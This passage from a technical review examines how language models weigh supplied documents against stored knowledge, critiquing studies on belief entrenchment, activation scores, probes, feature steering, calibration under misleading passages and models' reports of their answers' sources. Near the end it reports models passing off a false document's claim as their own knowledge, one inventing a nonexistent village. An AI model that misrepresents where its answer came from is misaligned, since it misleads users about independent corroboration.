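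### Growing surer without being challenged

A model can also become more confident simply by continuing to reason. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this using a property of Bayesian beliefs. On average, the belief after new evidence should equal the belief before it. The earlier example with the adviser satisfies this rule. At a confidence of 0.80, an adviser with 70% accuracy should agree 62% of the time and disagree 38% of the time, and

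0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80.

Disagreement changes confidence more than agreement does, but it happens less often. If a reasoner's current confidence were enough to predict whether it would rise or fall, the reasoner should already have adjusted it.

The Martingale Score M is the slope in a regression of the change in belief on the initial belief:

Δb = M · b + constant + error.

M is zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains on average 0.05 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.3.

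Researchers applied the score, M, to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another language model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on debates about values. Across all set-ups, telling the models to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it.

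Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates an initial belief too high, the next change will tend to look like a fall, which pushes M down. But models may begin with cautious phrases and state their view plainly only at the end. The judge would then record growing conviction when only the wording had changed, and this systematic error could produce positive scores. Two human raters broadly agreed with the judge, but they read the same text and could have made the same mistake.

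On forecasting questions, where the outcomes are known, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. This is a correlation across set-ups, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that it holds for paper decisions.

They also had each model debate a copy of itself that took the opposite side. On forecasts, M was negative in 12 of 18 set-ups, but none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. On questions of value and paper decisions, M remained positive in 35 of the 36 set-ups.

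## What activation measures show during a conflict

A model's answers and stated ratings show only the outcome of a conflict, while its activations also show the processing that leads to it. Some activation results could be taken as evidence that contradiction strengthens a model's stored knowledge. The result most likely to be read this way comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues compared a model's activations after true and false documents.

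### ECS and the combined score

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predicted next word. Liu and colleagues pair it with the external context score (ECS), also from earlier work, which measures how closely an answer resembles the supplied text. It relies on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one and give each earlier token a weight. For each word of the answer, the calculation takes the context tokens with the largest weights and averages their activations into a vector e. It then compares e with x, the activation vector of the answer word at the last layer:

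ECS = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The final ECS is an average over heads, layers and answer words.

A high ECS does not prove that the model's answer came from the text. A model that learned in training who directed *Stagecoach* would output "John Ford" with or without a document, and its activations would still resemble those produced by a document that names him.

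The combined score subtracts one measure from the other:

Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS

ECS and PKS have different scales, so Liu and colleagues choose λ to make the average of λ · PKS equal the average ECS. Ψ is then zero on average, and a positive value means ECS is high relative to PKS. They interpret a high Ψ as a sign that the model is relying on the context, and a low Ψ as a sign that its stored knowledge dominates or that a misleading text has confused it.

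### True, false and unrelated documents

The experiment used TriviaQA questions with three kinds of document. The true document was the evidence supplied with the question, which GPT-4o shortened if it exceeded 500 tokens. For the false document, GPT-4o replaced every mention of the right answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest unchanged. The unrelated document was the true document for a different question.

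The table gives the accuracy of four models in each condition. The last column is the share of questions on which the combined score was higher after the true document than after the false one.

| Model | No document | True | False | Unrelated | Score higher for true than false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 88.8% | 35.8% | 57.9% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1% | 84.5% | 31.4% | 46.5% | 70.2% |
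| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8% | 85.6% | 33.2% | 48.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 43.5% | 81.5% | 30.1% | 29.3% | 75.9% |

The last column averages 79.2%. The models' stated confidence was higher after the true document on only about 20% of questions.

Unrelated documents lowered accuracy by a surprising amount. Qwen 2.5 3B lost about 14 percentage points after an unrelated document and 13 after a false one. If researchers compared only the false document with the question alone, they would attribute the loss to contradiction, even though an irrelevant document can also cause it.

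Liu and colleagues also measured how each document changed the probability of the true answer:

gain = log P(true answer | question, document) − log P(true answer | question)

When a model already answers a question correctly without a document, the true answer is its stored answer. To test whether contradiction raises the probability of stored answers, we need the gain on those questions after a false document, with the unrelated document as a neutral comparison. But the published result is only that the gain was larger after the true document than after the false one on 84.8% of questions. That difference should appear whether or not the false document made the true answer more probable than it was with the question alone, because a text that names the right answer should raise its probability more than a text that names a wrong one.

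It is a little odd that the figure isn't closer to 100%, but some of the "true" documents may not have answered the question. In one published example, the question is whether Kiefer Sutherland or Christian Slater was born first, and the document is an article on *Young Guns II* that lists both actors in the cast but doesn't give their birth dates.

### Does a lower score mean more confidence in stored knowledge?

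Ψ tends to be lower after a false document. Although PKS enters Ψ with a minus sign, the lower value doesn't show that the contradiction made the model draw more on what it had learned. These invented values, with λ = 4, illustrate why.

| | ECS | PKS | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True document | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| False document, PKS rises | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| False document, ECS falls | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
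| False document, both fall | 0.33 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

All three false documents get the same combined score, although the feed-forward layers contribute more than before in one case and less in another. Liu and colleagues do not publish ECS and PKS separately for each kind of document. Their appendix plots both scores for three individual questions, but only with the original documents. PKS varied little in those plots, though it was higher in later layers and for the first words of the answer. ECS varied more from word to word.

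Even a confirmed rise in PKS would be hard to interpret as confidence, because the score doesn't show which answer became more probable. Feed-forward layers also process information that attention heads have already copied from the document. If a head copies "Spain" into the residual stream and the next feed-forward layer makes "Spain" much more probable, PKS is high even though the model is moving towards the context answer.

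There is also a problem with treating "false" as if it meant "conflicting". Without a document, the four models were wrong on 29% to 57% of the questions, and on those questions the true document contradicts the stored answer too. Suppose that the score registered nothing except agreement with the stored answer. It would then be higher for the true document whenever the stored answer was right. When the stored answer was wrong, both documents would normally contradict it and the comparison would be a coin toss. If a is the model's accuracy without a document, the true document would have the higher score on a share of

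a + (1 − a)/2

of the questions. This gives 85% for Llama 3 8B, 81% for Llama 2 7B, 78% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 72% for Qwen 2.5 3B. Llama 3 matches its figure almost exactly, which may be a coincidence, and Llama 2 falls short by 10 points. Both Qwen models exceed theirs, so agreement with the stored answer can't be the whole story for them. They may recognise some right answers that they can't recall unaided. Or the score may pick up traces of GPT-4o's editing, since the rest of a false document still describes the person or place that the edit removed. Splitting the results by whether the stored answer was right would help to separate these explanations.

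### Why stated confidence reached only 20%

Liu and colleagues count a success only if the model's stated confidence is strictly higher after the true document than after the false one, so equal ratings count as failures. The 20% figure looks far worse than guessing probably because many ratings were equal, not because the models stated higher confidence after false documents in the other 80% of cases.

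If a share t of the pairs are ties and the rest are decided at random, the success rate is (1 − t)/2. By this formula, a rate of 20% requires ties in 60% of the pairs, and the lowest rate, 10.9% for Llama 2 7B, requires 78%. The paper doesn't report a tie rate, but these values are plausible because models reuse a few round numbers. The combined score is continuous and hardly ever ties, so guessing would give it a success rate of about 50%.

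In another comparison, the ratings did vary with the document. When the models rated their confidence before answering, they gave higher ratings with the true document than with the unrelated one on 78.6% of questions, so the two ratings could have tied on at most 21.4%. Most likely, the models were reporting how far the document seemed to settle the question. A false document that names a plausible answer would seem to settle it as well as a true one.

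If ties do explain the result, counting each as half a success would raise the success rate for stated confidence to about 50%. Comparing 79% with 20% would therefore overstate the gap, but a gap would remain. The activations differed between true and false documents in a way that the ratings did not.

### Feed-forward activity in unfaithful answers

In research on retrieval, an answer is *unfaithful* if it contradicts the supplied document. Feed-forward layers are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, so unusual activity there might accompany such answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested this on Llama 3 8B. Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of units, called neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to its activation a. The researchers counted the share of the d neurons in a layer with a positive activation,

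R = (number of neurons with a > 0) / d,

and averaged it over the words of the answer. In most layers, R was about the same for faithful and unfaithful answers. In a narrow band of middle-to-late layers it was higher for the unfaithful ones. Like PKS, R measures an amount of activity. It gives a barely active neuron the same weight as a very active one, and doesn't show which answer the neurons support.

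The researchers asked the model each question several times without a document and took its most common reply as the stored answer. Two language models, GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, then judged whether that reply conflicted with an accurate document. In this comparison, an "unfaithful" answer is a stored answer that disagrees with the document, which usually makes it wrong, while a "faithful" one agrees with the document and is usually right. The two groups differ in correctness, and probably in question difficulty, as well as in reliance on stored knowledge, and any of these differences could explain the extra activity.

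Huang and colleagues then multiplied the activations in the suspect layers by a factor below 1, and the log loss of the unfaithful answers rose. This measurement is more direct than R because it tracks the probability of fixed answers, and it shows that those answers depend on the suppressed layers.

The rise doesn't show that the layers favour those answers, though, because suppression might also make the context answer less probable. The intervention would show that they favour the stored answer only if it lowered that answer's probability by a larger factor than the context answer's.

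The full method adds a round of fine-tuning after the suppression, to make the model rely more on the document. Part of the training loss is

max(0, γ − log P(y | question, document) + log P(y | question)),

where y is the right answer and γ is a margin. The loss shrinks as the document makes a bigger difference to the answer's probability. Take an answer with a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.2 without it. The model can lower this loss by raising the first number to 0.9, or equally well by cutting the second to 0.133. The second route makes the model worse at answering from memory, which would count as better use of the document. Another term in the loss rewards raising the probability with the document, so training doesn't depend on this route alone.

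The full method, which combines the suppression with fine-tuning, improved faithfulness by an average of 6.17% on the researchers' own benchmark and 54.63% on ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual documents. These gains therefore can't be credited to the feed-forward layers alone.

### Conflicts within stored knowledge

Huang and colleagues discarded every question for which the model's most common reply made up less than half of the samples. After this filter and the check by two judges, 31,626 of 52,682 questions remained. Removing unstable questions is sensible for their purpose, but it also removes many cases in which a model's stored knowledge conflicts with itself.

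Such cases blur the distinction between stored answer and context answer. Suppose the training text gives two birthplaces for a singer, and the model assigns Lyon a probability of 0.45 and Lille 0.40. A document that names Lille contradicts the stored answer, Lyon, but agrees with something else the model learned. If the model replies "Lille", an experimenter would record that it followed the document, although the document may only have shifted the choice between two answers the model already considered almost equally likely. A rise in PKS would also be ambiguous, because the feed-forward layers could be promoting either city.

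Layer-by-layer measurements could help if they tracked both stored candidates and compared the result with a document that names a third city. If Lyon's probability fell and Lille's did not rise, that would suggest the document weakened the first memory. If Lille's probability rose before the attention heads had brought in the document's answer, the increase would have to come from the model's own weights. Comparing the total for "stored knowledge" with the total for "context" would hide both patterns.

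### Detecting a conflict and predicting its outcome

Probes on the residual stream can detect when a document contradicts a model's stored answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama models questions with a document that either supported or contradicted the stored answer. They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last position before the answer to distinguish the two cases. On Llama 3 8B, the probe did no better than chance in the early layers, improved from about layer 8, and reached around 90% accuracy at layers 13 and 14.

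Near-chance accuracy in the early layers suggests that the probe wasn't relying on simple word clues, but it could still have detected something other than disagreement with memory. One of the datasets, NQSwap, creates contradictions by swapping a name inside an existing passage, and a middle layer might encode that the new name doesn't fit the rest of the text. A good control would use the same edited passages with questions to which the model has no stored answer. If the probe still classified these cases as conflicts, it would be detecting the edit.

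Zhao and colleagues trained a second probe to predict which answer the model would give after a contradicting document. It performed best at around layers 16 and 17, slightly later than where the conflict probe did. They suggest that the model detects the conflict before selecting a source. The order of the layers is consistent with this, but a probe's best layer shows only where information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model first uses it.

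The activations also had a different shape depending on the choice. When Llama 3 8B followed the context, its residual stream was more *skewed*, meaning that a few of its numbers were large and most were small. The difference was clearest from layer 20 to layer 30, and Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern. One of the three indices that the researchers used, the Hoyer index, is

Hoyer = (√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1),

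where d is the number of entries in the vector h, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖h‖₂ is the vector's ordinary length. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 and (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, although both have a length of 2.

Neither ‖h‖₁ nor ‖h‖₂ differed significantly between the two kinds of answer. An index built from them can still differ, because their ratio can shift reliably even when each norm varies a lot from question to question. The pattern appeared only in the residual stream, not in the separate outputs of the feed-forward layers and attention heads, so the skew can't be traced to one kind of component.

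The study doesn't show that a more skewed activation vector means a more confident model, because it doesn't compare skewness with token probabilities or correctness. Copying a name from the prompt might produce a skewed vector however confident the model is. If skewness did track confidence, the result would count against the claim about stored knowledge, because the vectors were less skewed when the model kept its stored answer.

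### Changing the source by editing activations

A correlation between activations and answers can come from a third factor. For example, a hard question might change a model's activations and also make the model more likely to follow a document. An intervention avoids this problem by changing the activations while keeping the question and the document the same. If the answer changes, the edited activations must affect it.

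The same group did this in a follow-up. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Each remaining feature is supposed to correspond to one recognisable property. Their method has four steps:

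1. Collect activations from conflicts in which the model gave the context answer and from conflicts in which it gave the stored answer.
2. Pick the features whose values are most informative about which answer the model gave.
3. Assign each feature to the context or to stored knowledge, according to the group in which its average is higher.
4. On a new question, subtract the features of the unwanted source from the activations and add those of the wanted source.

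The edit is limited in size. Suppose the aim is to bring out the stored answer. If a context feature averages 2.0 in its own group but is only 1.5 on this question, the program removes 1.5, leaving the feature at zero. If a stored-knowledge feature averages 3.0 but is 1.0 on this question, the program adds 2.0. A multiplier then sets the overall strength of the edit.

Without editing, the three tested models gave the stored answer on 17% to 27% of conflicting questions. An older method, which adds one fixed direction to the activations, raised that share from 26.6% to 37.9% for Llama 3 8B on NQSwap. Zhao and colleagues report that their feature edits controlled whether a model used its stored knowledge or the context about 10% more accurately than earlier methods of editing activations, and about 15% more accurately than methods that contrast two sets of output scores. The edits could also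 steer models towards the context. They needed fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers of Gemma 2 9B.

These results show that editing a small set of features can influence which source a model uses. They do not show that the same features explain its ordinary choices, because an edited network may be in a state that no normal prompt produces. The results also count answers without measuring their probabilities, so a switch from the context answer to the stored one counts the same whether the model assigns the stored answer a probability of 0.9, or 0.4 with the context answer at 0.35.

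### Entropy neurons and mixed attention heads

Some neurons seem to act on confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe *entropy neurons*, which change the spread of the output distribution but have little direct effect on any particular word. They work through normalisation, the step before the final logits that divides the residual stream by its size. An entropy neuron adds a vector in a direction that contributes almost nothing to the logits directly, but the vector makes the residual stream larger, so the division shrinks everything else in it.

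In simplified form, let h be the residual stream and v the neuron's contribution, perpendicular to h. The logits are then multiplied by

‖h‖ / ‖h + v‖.

If v is √3 times as long as h, the sum is twice as long as h and every logit halves. This is the same as temperature scaling with T = 2, so the probabilities become more even but the ranking of the words stays the same.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) report that these neurons suppress copying from the context during conflicts, and that ablating them (removing their normal activity) significantly changed what the models generated. Rescaling alone can't explain all of that, because it never changes which word is most likely. If a model that always picks the most likely word switches answers after the ablation, the neurons must also affect some words more than others. The ablation therefore shows that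 the neurons influence both where the answer comes from and how spread out the probabilities are, and a change in either one is weak evidence about the other.

Attention heads are just as hard to assign to one role. Earlier research divided the influential heads into memory heads, which promote the stored answer, and context heads, which promote the context answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that highly influential heads often promote both answers. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the stored answer, Argentina, and 3 to the logit of the context answer, Spain. Removing the head lowers both logits and reduces Spain's lead by only 1. An experimenter who measured only Argentina's logit would classify the head as a memory head.

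One remedy is to run the model twice. The first run records the outputs of selected attention heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs to the calculation. In tests on six model architectures and 11 datasets, this steered models towards either the context or what they already knew.

### Conflict as competition between stable states

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose a single description that covers both conflicts and invented answers. They use the idea of an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from any nearby starting point, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. The set of starting points that lead there is the attractor's basin. In their account, each fact a model has learned forms a basin in the space of the model's activations, and recalling the fact means settling into that basin.

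When the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, it pulls the activations away from the basin, the region they settle into when the model recalls that fact. If the model never learned the fact, there is no basin and the activations drift. According to the research, the output can look equally confident in both cases, and a conflict disrupts recall without raising the output's entropy.

Entropy can stay the same even when the outcomes are very different. The football example from the start shows this, if we count all the other answers as one option.

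| | Argentina (stored) | Spain (context) | Others | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Text A | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Text B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Text C | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

Entropy falls slightly after text C, which strengthens the stored answer, and falls further after text A, which almost eliminates that answer. Low entropy during a conflict shows that the model strongly favors one answer, but not which one.

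To test the account, Liang and colleagues created fictional entities with unique codes and taught the codes to a model through small sets of added weights, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They then measured how far the activations were from the nearest learned basin. This distance separated correct recall from invented answers much better than output entropy did. It rejected no correct answers, whereas a threshold on entropy had to reject most of them to separate the two. They report the same separation when a model without the added weights answered ordinary factual questions.

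That result concerns facts the model had learned and facts it hadn't, and may not hold for conflicts. In a conflict, the activations might be close to the wrong basin, and the distance to the nearest basin would still be short. Arbitrary codes are also simpler than real facts, which can be worded in many ways and are connected to one another.

The researchers' more convincing point is that a conflict can change which answer a model gives without making the output look uncertain. Their broader conclusion, that monitoring based on a model's output is blind by design, goes too far as a general claim, since token probability was a fairly good guide to which answers were right in Xia and colleagues' tests.

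### Which measures concern confidence

Of all these quantities, only a probability attached to a named answer measures confidence in that answer.

| Measure | What a change in it can show |
|---|---|
| ECS | The answer resembles the attended text more or less closely |
| PKS, or the share of active neurons | The feed-forward layers did more or less, for whichever answer |
| Combined score | ECS changed relative to PKS |
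| Conflict probe | The document contradicts the stored answer, or shows signs of editing |
| Skewness of the residual stream | The model is likely to follow the context |
| Entropy | The model is more or less settled, on whichever answer |
| Probability of a fixed answer | Confidence in that answer rose or fell |

ECS, skewness and the source-predicting probe provide evidence about which source a model uses, not how confident it is. PKS and the share of active neurons are weaker evidence about the source, because feed-forward layers also process the context. Entropy does measure confidence, but only across the distribution as a whole. The log loss that Huang and colleagues measured and the likelihood gain that Liu and colleagues defined are both calculated for fixed answers. However, the log loss results show the effect of suppressing layers, and the published likelihood gain results compare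 documents with each other, so neither shows whether contradiction raised the probability of a stored answer.

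## Whether confidence still matches accuracy when the context misleads

Misleading text can make a model much more overconfident by lowering its accuracy while leaving its confidence in its final answers unchanged. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 85% and it is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident by 5 percentage points. If misleading text cuts its accuracy to 50% and its mean confidence stays at 85%, its overconfidence grows to 35 points.

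The same drop in accuracy can affect discrimination in different ways. Say the model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.95 and 50 at 0.75.

| | Right at 0.95 | Right at 0.75 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading text | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Misleading text, case 1 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Misleading text, case 2 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.40 |

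In case 1, someone who knew how often the texts were misleading could restore calibration by subtracting 0.35 from every confidence value. In case 2, the more confident answers are wrong more often, so a user who checked the least confident answers first would find fewer errors than one who checked at random.

### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how different kinds of retrieved passage affect stated confidence. Their controlled test used Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The models answered questions from four sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, StrategyQA (which has yes-or-no answers) and Bamboogle. There were four retrieval settings:

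1. One passage that supports the true answer.
2. The true passage and two irrelevant ones.
3. The true passage and two that are on the topic but don't answer the question.
4. The true passage and two that support a wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages. The table averages ECE and AUROC over the four question sets and three positions of the true passage. The last column compares mean confidence on Natural Questions and Bamboogle with mean confidence when only the true passage is given.

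| Passages | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama | ECE, DeepSeek | AUROC, DeepSeek | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 | – |
| True and irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 | Higher |
| True and related | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 | Higher |
| True and contradictory | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | About the same |

According to the study's abstract, contradictory and irrelevant passages both made overconfidence worse. Irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence, while contradictory passages lowered their accuracy and left mean confidence about the same, as in the opening example. On the two question sets where confidence is reported, contradictory passages raised the ECE by about 0.34 for Llama and 0.31 for the DeepSeek model. If the models were overconfident throughout, their accuracy must have fallen by roughly 34 and 31 percentage points.

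Contradictory passages have a much larger and better-supported effect than irrelevant ones. For the DeepSeek model, irrelevant passages raised the ECE by about 0.01, well within the margin of error, which is 0.035 even for the larger question sets. Contradictory passages reduced discrimination to chance. On StrategyQA, the AUROC was below 0.5 for both models and as low as 0.29 for Llama, which resembles case 2.

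Liu, Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that the position of the true passage doesn't explain the damage. Still, Llama's confidence tracked its correctness better when the true passage came last among contradictory ones (ECE 0.445, AUROC 0.60) than when it came first (ECE 0.525, AUROC 0.43).

These results don't show that a model becomes more confident in its stored knowledge when the context contradicts it. The passages contradicted each other, and the study did not record whether the model's stored answer agreed with the true passage or the false ones. Two of the three passages were false, so a model that went with the majority would often have been wrong. Mean confidence also covers only the final answers.

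The contrast was sharper without the true passage. With only false passages, Llama's ECE was 0.78 and its AUROC was 0.42. With only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.27 and its AUROC was 0.74, which was higher than with the true passage alone. Llama's confidence was fairly informative about whether it knew the answer when nothing in the prompt answered the question. A plausible false passage made its confidence uninformative, probably because the passage seemed to answer the question, as the false documents did in the experiment by Liu, Jain and colleagues.

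With real search results, calibration was poor for all four models tested, which also included Qwen 2.5 7B and a DeepSeek version of a Qwen model. The average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58. Calibration was even worse when the models answered from memory. With the same plain style of prompt, the ECE was 0.54 to 0.68 from memory and 0.42 to 0.55 with search results. Misleading passages therefore harm calibration compared with good ones, but retrieval as a whole still improved it, perhaps mainly because the models answered more questions correctly.

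### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained the models to follow three rules. If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its stored knowledge, with the confidence it would have without them. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should again rely on stored knowledge. The training method, also called NOVA, has five steps:

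1. Combine three passages for each HotpotQA training question, so that the set contains a contradiction, or a true passage with harmless noise, or nothing useful.
2. Have the model write 16 replies to each question. Each reply classifies the passages, applies the rules, and gives an answer and a confidence.
3. Discard replies that have the wrong format, misclassify a passage or don't mention the rules.
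4. For each question, keep the reply with the lowest Brier score.
5. Balance the three kinds of passage set, then fine-tune the model on the remaining replies.

The filtering is severe. Llama wrote 96,000 replies, of which 1,945 remained. No stronger model wrote the replies, although Gemini wrote the passages.

The table compares the trained models with two simpler alternatives on test questions with three passages each. The second column shows results for an ordinary prompt, the third for adding the rules to that prompt without training, and the fourth for training the model on the selected answers and confidence values but not the reasoning.

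| Model | ECE, ordinary | ECE, rules in prompt | ECE, labels only | ECE, NOVA | AUROC, ordinary → NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 | 0.605 → 0.751 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.730 → 0.768 |
| DeepSeek, Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 | 0.657 → 0.679 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 | 0.654 → 0.723 |

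NOVA lowered the ECE by 0.109 on average. The rules in the prompt achieved about half that reduction without training, but they worsened discrimination in three of the four models, whereas training improved it in all four. Training on labels alone did not improve ECE on average, which suggests that the written assessment of the passages matters.

The gains carried over to some new conditions. The average ECE still fell by 0.080 when there were five passages instead of three, and from 0.49 to 0.30 when the passages were real results from Contriever, a neural search system. These tests mainly changed the passages, and all the questions still asked for short factual answers. Calibration also remained poor. The DeepSeek Qwen model, for example, still had an ECE of 0.415 with Contriever. The study did not test models larger than 8 billion parameters, long answers, or specialised fields such as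 medicine and law.

In one example, Llama had to name the home planet of Kang, an alien in *The Simpsons*. The true passage named Rigel VII, and two false ones named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before the training, Llama wrote that the passages conflicted, then answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. After the training, it wrote that it couldn't rely on the passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which appears in none of them, with 10% confidence. This answer is also wrong, but a user would know from the low confidence not to trust it.

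The first rule makes the model set aside the true passage along with the false ones, so if its stored answer is wrong, it loses its best chance of being right. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept this drawback in exchange for cautious confidence. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points in three of the models but fell by about 5 in Llama.

The fourth step can also train the model to be overconfident. Suppose a model gets a question right in 4 of its 16 replies, and one of the right replies states 95% confidence. That reply has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is better than the 0.01 for a wrong reply that states 10%. The model is then trained to state 95% on a question it gets right a quarter of the time. CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage described earlier, reduces this problem by including the success rate over all replies in its target. NOVA's selection probably still helps because it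 removes so many confident errors, but it doesn't teach the model its actual chance of being right.

### Whether models can name the source of an answer

If a model could report that an answer came from a document, a user who distrusted the document could discount the answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce such reports. They gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). The expected report was "context" when the document named Paris or Tokyo as the capital, and "knowledge" when it was about Canada or the weather, because the model then had to answer from memory.

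A model might report the source of its answer by rereading the document, checking the answer against its stored knowledge, or using traces left by the process of answering. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers edited the key-value cache after the answer but before the question about its source. The cache stores vectors for every token the model has processed, so that attention heads can use them at later positions.

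Removing the document from the cache or replacing it never changed the report in the main test. The models could quote the replacement, but their reports still matched the original document. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the run the vectors came from. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" after a sentence about snow now reported "context", although the only document in its prompt was still the sentence about snow.

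The report therefore depends on information the model computed while answering. Similarly, Gemma's confidence rating draws on an estimate it forms before anyone asks for a rating. In the two smaller models, most of the relevant information lay along a few directions in activation space. Copying only the components along those directions changed 98% to 100% of reports, while copying all the other components changed about 1% or none.

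Moving the activations along some of the same directions during the answer could also change which source the model used. The researchers always pushed against the instruction in the prompt, which switched 51% to 71% of answers from the document to memory, and 73% to 85% from memory to the document. This suggests that the state behind the report is connected to the choice of source, and that the report is not just made up afterwards.

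But that doesn't make the reports reliable. The researchers kept only runs in which the unedited answer and report were as expected, so their figures of 100% measure the effect of the edits, not the accuracy of the reports. It is also unclear what an accurate report would be when the model's knowledge and the document agree. If a model knows that Paris is the capital of France and the document confirms it, a report of "context" may mean only that a relevant document was present. Afendulev and colleagues note that their directions could represent whether evidence is available, whether the model uses it, or both.

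### Whether models can tell how strongly the sources compete

A report that an answer came from "context" or "knowledge" also omits how strongly the model preferred that source. A model that barely preferred the document to its stored answer should express more doubt than one with no stored answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined whether written reasoning and confidence ratings reveal the strength of this preference. The preprint follows the same author's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* and again uses false claims about obscure and well-known subjects. Eight model set-ups wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave a final answer.

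For obscure subjects, the study compared two prompts. One presented the false claim after the model's earlier answer, and the other told the model to use its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The reasoning in the two responses was still very similar. The cosine similarity between their text embeddings was 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for texts about different questions. For instance, when asked about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about his comets and his guitar teaching whether it accepted or rejected the false claim that he was a politician.

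The method probably exaggerates the similarity. Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so a sentence and its negation can score as very similar. The analysis also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before the comparison, and those phrases are where a model would indicate its source. The result still shows that a long list of facts is poor evidence of why a model gave its answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly differed when its answer did, and that finding is based on 12 pairs.

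Confidence ratings partly tracked accuracy. For obscure subjects, the average rating was 4.42 when a model rejected the false claim, 2.98 when it accepted it, and 3.70 when it gave neither answer. But the ratings correlated only weakly (0.134) with whether the model had answered correctly before seeing the claim, explaining about 2% of the variance. Each model rated its confidence after reasoning, when it may have largely settled on an answer, so the rating may reflect that decision more than the strength of its stored knowledge.

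The higher ratings of models that resisted are not evidence that contradiction strengthens belief, because the selection effect is enough to explain them.

Claude's ratings seemed to be an exception. Across all the prompts, its confidence had almost no correlation with its final decision (−0.02, compared with −0.16 to −0.23 for the six set-ups from other developers). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude confidently accepting claims it had been told to treat with caution. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the correlation was −0.59 for obscure subjects under just the two prompts described above, one of which urged caution. A more likely cause is that the pooled data included a third prompt, which told models to answer only from the document. Under that prompt, almost every reply followed the document, and the rating meant confidence in the document.

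Models also sometimes presented the document's claim as something they already knew. Of the replies that followed the document, an automatic search flagged between 3.6% (DeepSeek R1) and 15.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) for this. These are upper limits, because about 40% of the flagged replies were false alarms. In one case, a false document linked The Hague to Douglas County. Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. A user who read this would think two independent sources agreed, when both claims came from the same false text.

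### Detecting a conflict from a loss of confidence

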